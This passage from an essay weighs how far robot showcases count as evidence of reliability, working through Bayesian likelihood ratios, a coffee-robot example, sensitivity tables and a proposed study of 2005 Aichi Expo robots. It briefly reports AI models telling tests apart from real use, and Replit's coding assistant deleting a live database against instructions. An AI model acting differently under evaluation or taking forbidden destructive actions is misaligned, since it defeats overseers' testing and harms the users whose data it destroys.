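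Remote panels should work well for chatbots and office software, but they can't be used to check whether a robot spills coffee. Sponsors also lead the trials, so readers have reason to ask who chose the tasks. FRAME was still developing its infrastructure when the white paper came out, so its value so far lies mostly in its design. A café manager would find the robot guides more useful at the fair, and FRAME more useful for deciding what to measure during a trial in the café.

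### A showcase that would deserve nearly full weight

A company with a reliable coffee robot could design a showcase that buyers would have little reason to discount. It would announce in advance the date, the software version, the number of cups and what counts as a good cup. Someone from outside the company would pick the machine from stock and draw the orders at random from real café sales. An independent observer would log every intervention, and the company would publish every attempt, including abandoned ones. The company would then place the same version in several cafés and publish the same counts from them for six months.

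The number of cups needed depends on what the buyer wants to rule out. If the alternative is a robot that gets half its orders wrong, seven good cups in a row raise the buyer's belief that the robot is 95% reliable from 20% to 95%. If the alternative is a robot that gets 90% right, it takes 81 good cups in a row. But a robot that is 95% reliable will spoil some cups, and each spoiled cup halves the odds, so reaching the same level of belief would take about 260 cups on average.

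The company could save some effort by ending the trials as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Physical AI* describes a test of this kind for comparing robot control programs, which needed up to 32% fewer trials than an alternative with the same accuracy. The company should publish its stopping rule before the trials begin, so that nobody can accuse it of stopping when the results happened to look good.

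A long live broadcast would satisfy only part of this design. IEEE RAS's *Robots in Society, Business and Culture* (2026) describes a May 2026 livestream that showed humanoid robots sorting packages for several days. It gave viewers far more to count than a short video would, but many commented that people were secretly controlling the robots. Brett Adcock, chief executive of the robot maker Figure, responded to the suggestion, but an independent log would have been more convincing than any response from a company.

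The months in cafés matter because people may take better care of a robot while the public is watching. A general-purpose AI system may itself behave differently while being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a developer can miss dangerous capabilities before release.

Even this showcase should get slightly less than full weight, because the company would still choose whether to hold it, and a company with a poor robot would not volunteer.

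### If the inputs are guesses

The 80% rescue rate and the 20% prior in the example are both guesses. A buyer who takes the three cups at face value is also guessing, because that assumes a rescue rate of zero. A company could reasonably complain that a hostile critic can choose numbers that make any showcase worthless. Trying a range of values shows whether the conclusion depends on the guesses.

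| Belief before the showcase | No hidden help | 50% of failures rescued | 80% rescued | 95% rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27% | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| 20% | 63% | 35% | 25% | 21% |
| 50% | 87% | 69% | 57% | 52% |

Suppose the café would gain $3,000 from a reliable robot and lose $7,000 on an unreliable one. It should then buy only if the chance that the robot is reliable is above 70%. Only one of the 12 results is that high, and it requires both an optimistic buyer and no hidden help. People who disagree about the inputs can therefore still agree that three cups are not enough evidence to buy the robot. For an optimistic buyer, the most useful thing to find out is whether anyone was helping it.

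Engineers who assess safety-critical software handle uncertain priors more strictly. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior. It uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only as much of the prior as they can defend. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of someone who is 80% confident that a failure rate is below one in 1,000. Of all the priors that fit that statement, the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim being assessed.

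Suppose the café manager is 20% confident that the robot is at least 95% reliable, can't defend any more detailed belief, and wants to know whether it is at least 90% reliable. In the worst case, a good robot is exactly 95% reliable and a bad one is just under 90%. Three good cups raise the manager's confidence from 20% to only 23%, and 30 good cups raise it to 56%, even if nobody was helping the robot. The 63% in the original example depended on assuming that a bad robot would be very bad.

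Read the Sequences warns against using selection and hidden help as reasons to ignore whatever one dislikes. Someone who discounts every success because the company chose it should also discount a viral clip of a fall, because viewers chose that. Even a discounted showcase usually provides some evidence. As dkl9 (2023) points out in *Clever arguments give weak evidence, not zero*, it is hard to make a convincing one-sided argument for many false claims. It is likewise hard to stage a convincing showcase with a robot that can't hold a cup.

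### Would sceptics miss real progress?

People who discount every showcase might go on doubting robots long after the robots have become good, mainly if they round weak evidence down to zero. This is a serious worry, given how quickly the half-marathon robots in Beijing improved. In the example with the hidden helper, three good cups have a likelihood ratio of 1.33. If the robot makes three good cups at each of five showcases, and the results are independent, the combined ratio is about 4.2 and the buyer's belief rises from 20% to 51%. A sceptic who dismissed each showcase would still be at 20%.

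It also helps to separate beliefs about capability from beliefs about reliability. Suppose a company shows a robot tying a shoelace, and a viewer had thought there was a 20% chance that it could do this by itself. If it can, the viewer gives the demonstration a 90% chance of succeeding. If it can't, only a hidden operator could produce the same result, and the viewer puts the chance of that at 5%. The likelihood ratio is 18, so one success raises the viewer's belief that the robot can tie a shoelace to 82%. The viewer could reasonably be impressed and still not know whether the robot succeeds half the time or nearly always.

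Rabanser and colleagues give the example of Replit's coding assistant, a capable agent that deleted a live database despite being told not to.

Evidence of new capability should still affect the prior for the next showcase. If robots begin to do several tasks that they could not do a year earlier, a buyer who still relies on the record of older machines will set that prior too low. A sceptic should decide in advance what evidence would change their mind, such as a month of published results from ten cafés, and then look for it.

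### Following showcases to what came later

No published study seems to have followed a defined group of showcases and recorded how the systems performed in later use. Such a study would greatly improve estimates of priors and likelihood ratios.

One suitable group is the prototype robots exhibited in June 2005 at the World Expo in Aichi, Japan. Gizmodo reports that a Japanese government agency showed 65 of them under the theme "A 2020 City: Living with Robots". Taipei Times' *Robots put through their paces at Aichi World Expo* (2005) describes robots that hit fastballs, drew portraits and taught the waltz, and says that developers thought most would need several more years of testing before public use. Ishikawa (2005), one of the organisers, was more optimistic and predicted that many of the robots would be part of daily life 15 years later.

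The year 2020 has passed, so researchers could now check which of the 65 robots went into regular use, how often those robots failed and how well each had performed at the exhibition. If 13 had reached regular use, the rate would be 20%, with a margin of error from about 12% to 31%. If 12 of those 13 and 39 of the other 52 had performed without a fault at the exhibition, a faultless performance would have a likelihood ratio of 1.23. It would raise a buyer's belief that a robot will reach regular use from 20% to about 24%.

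These counts are invented, and real ones would need careful interpretation. A robot that had never dropped anything might still have disappeared because it cost too much or its maker lost interest.
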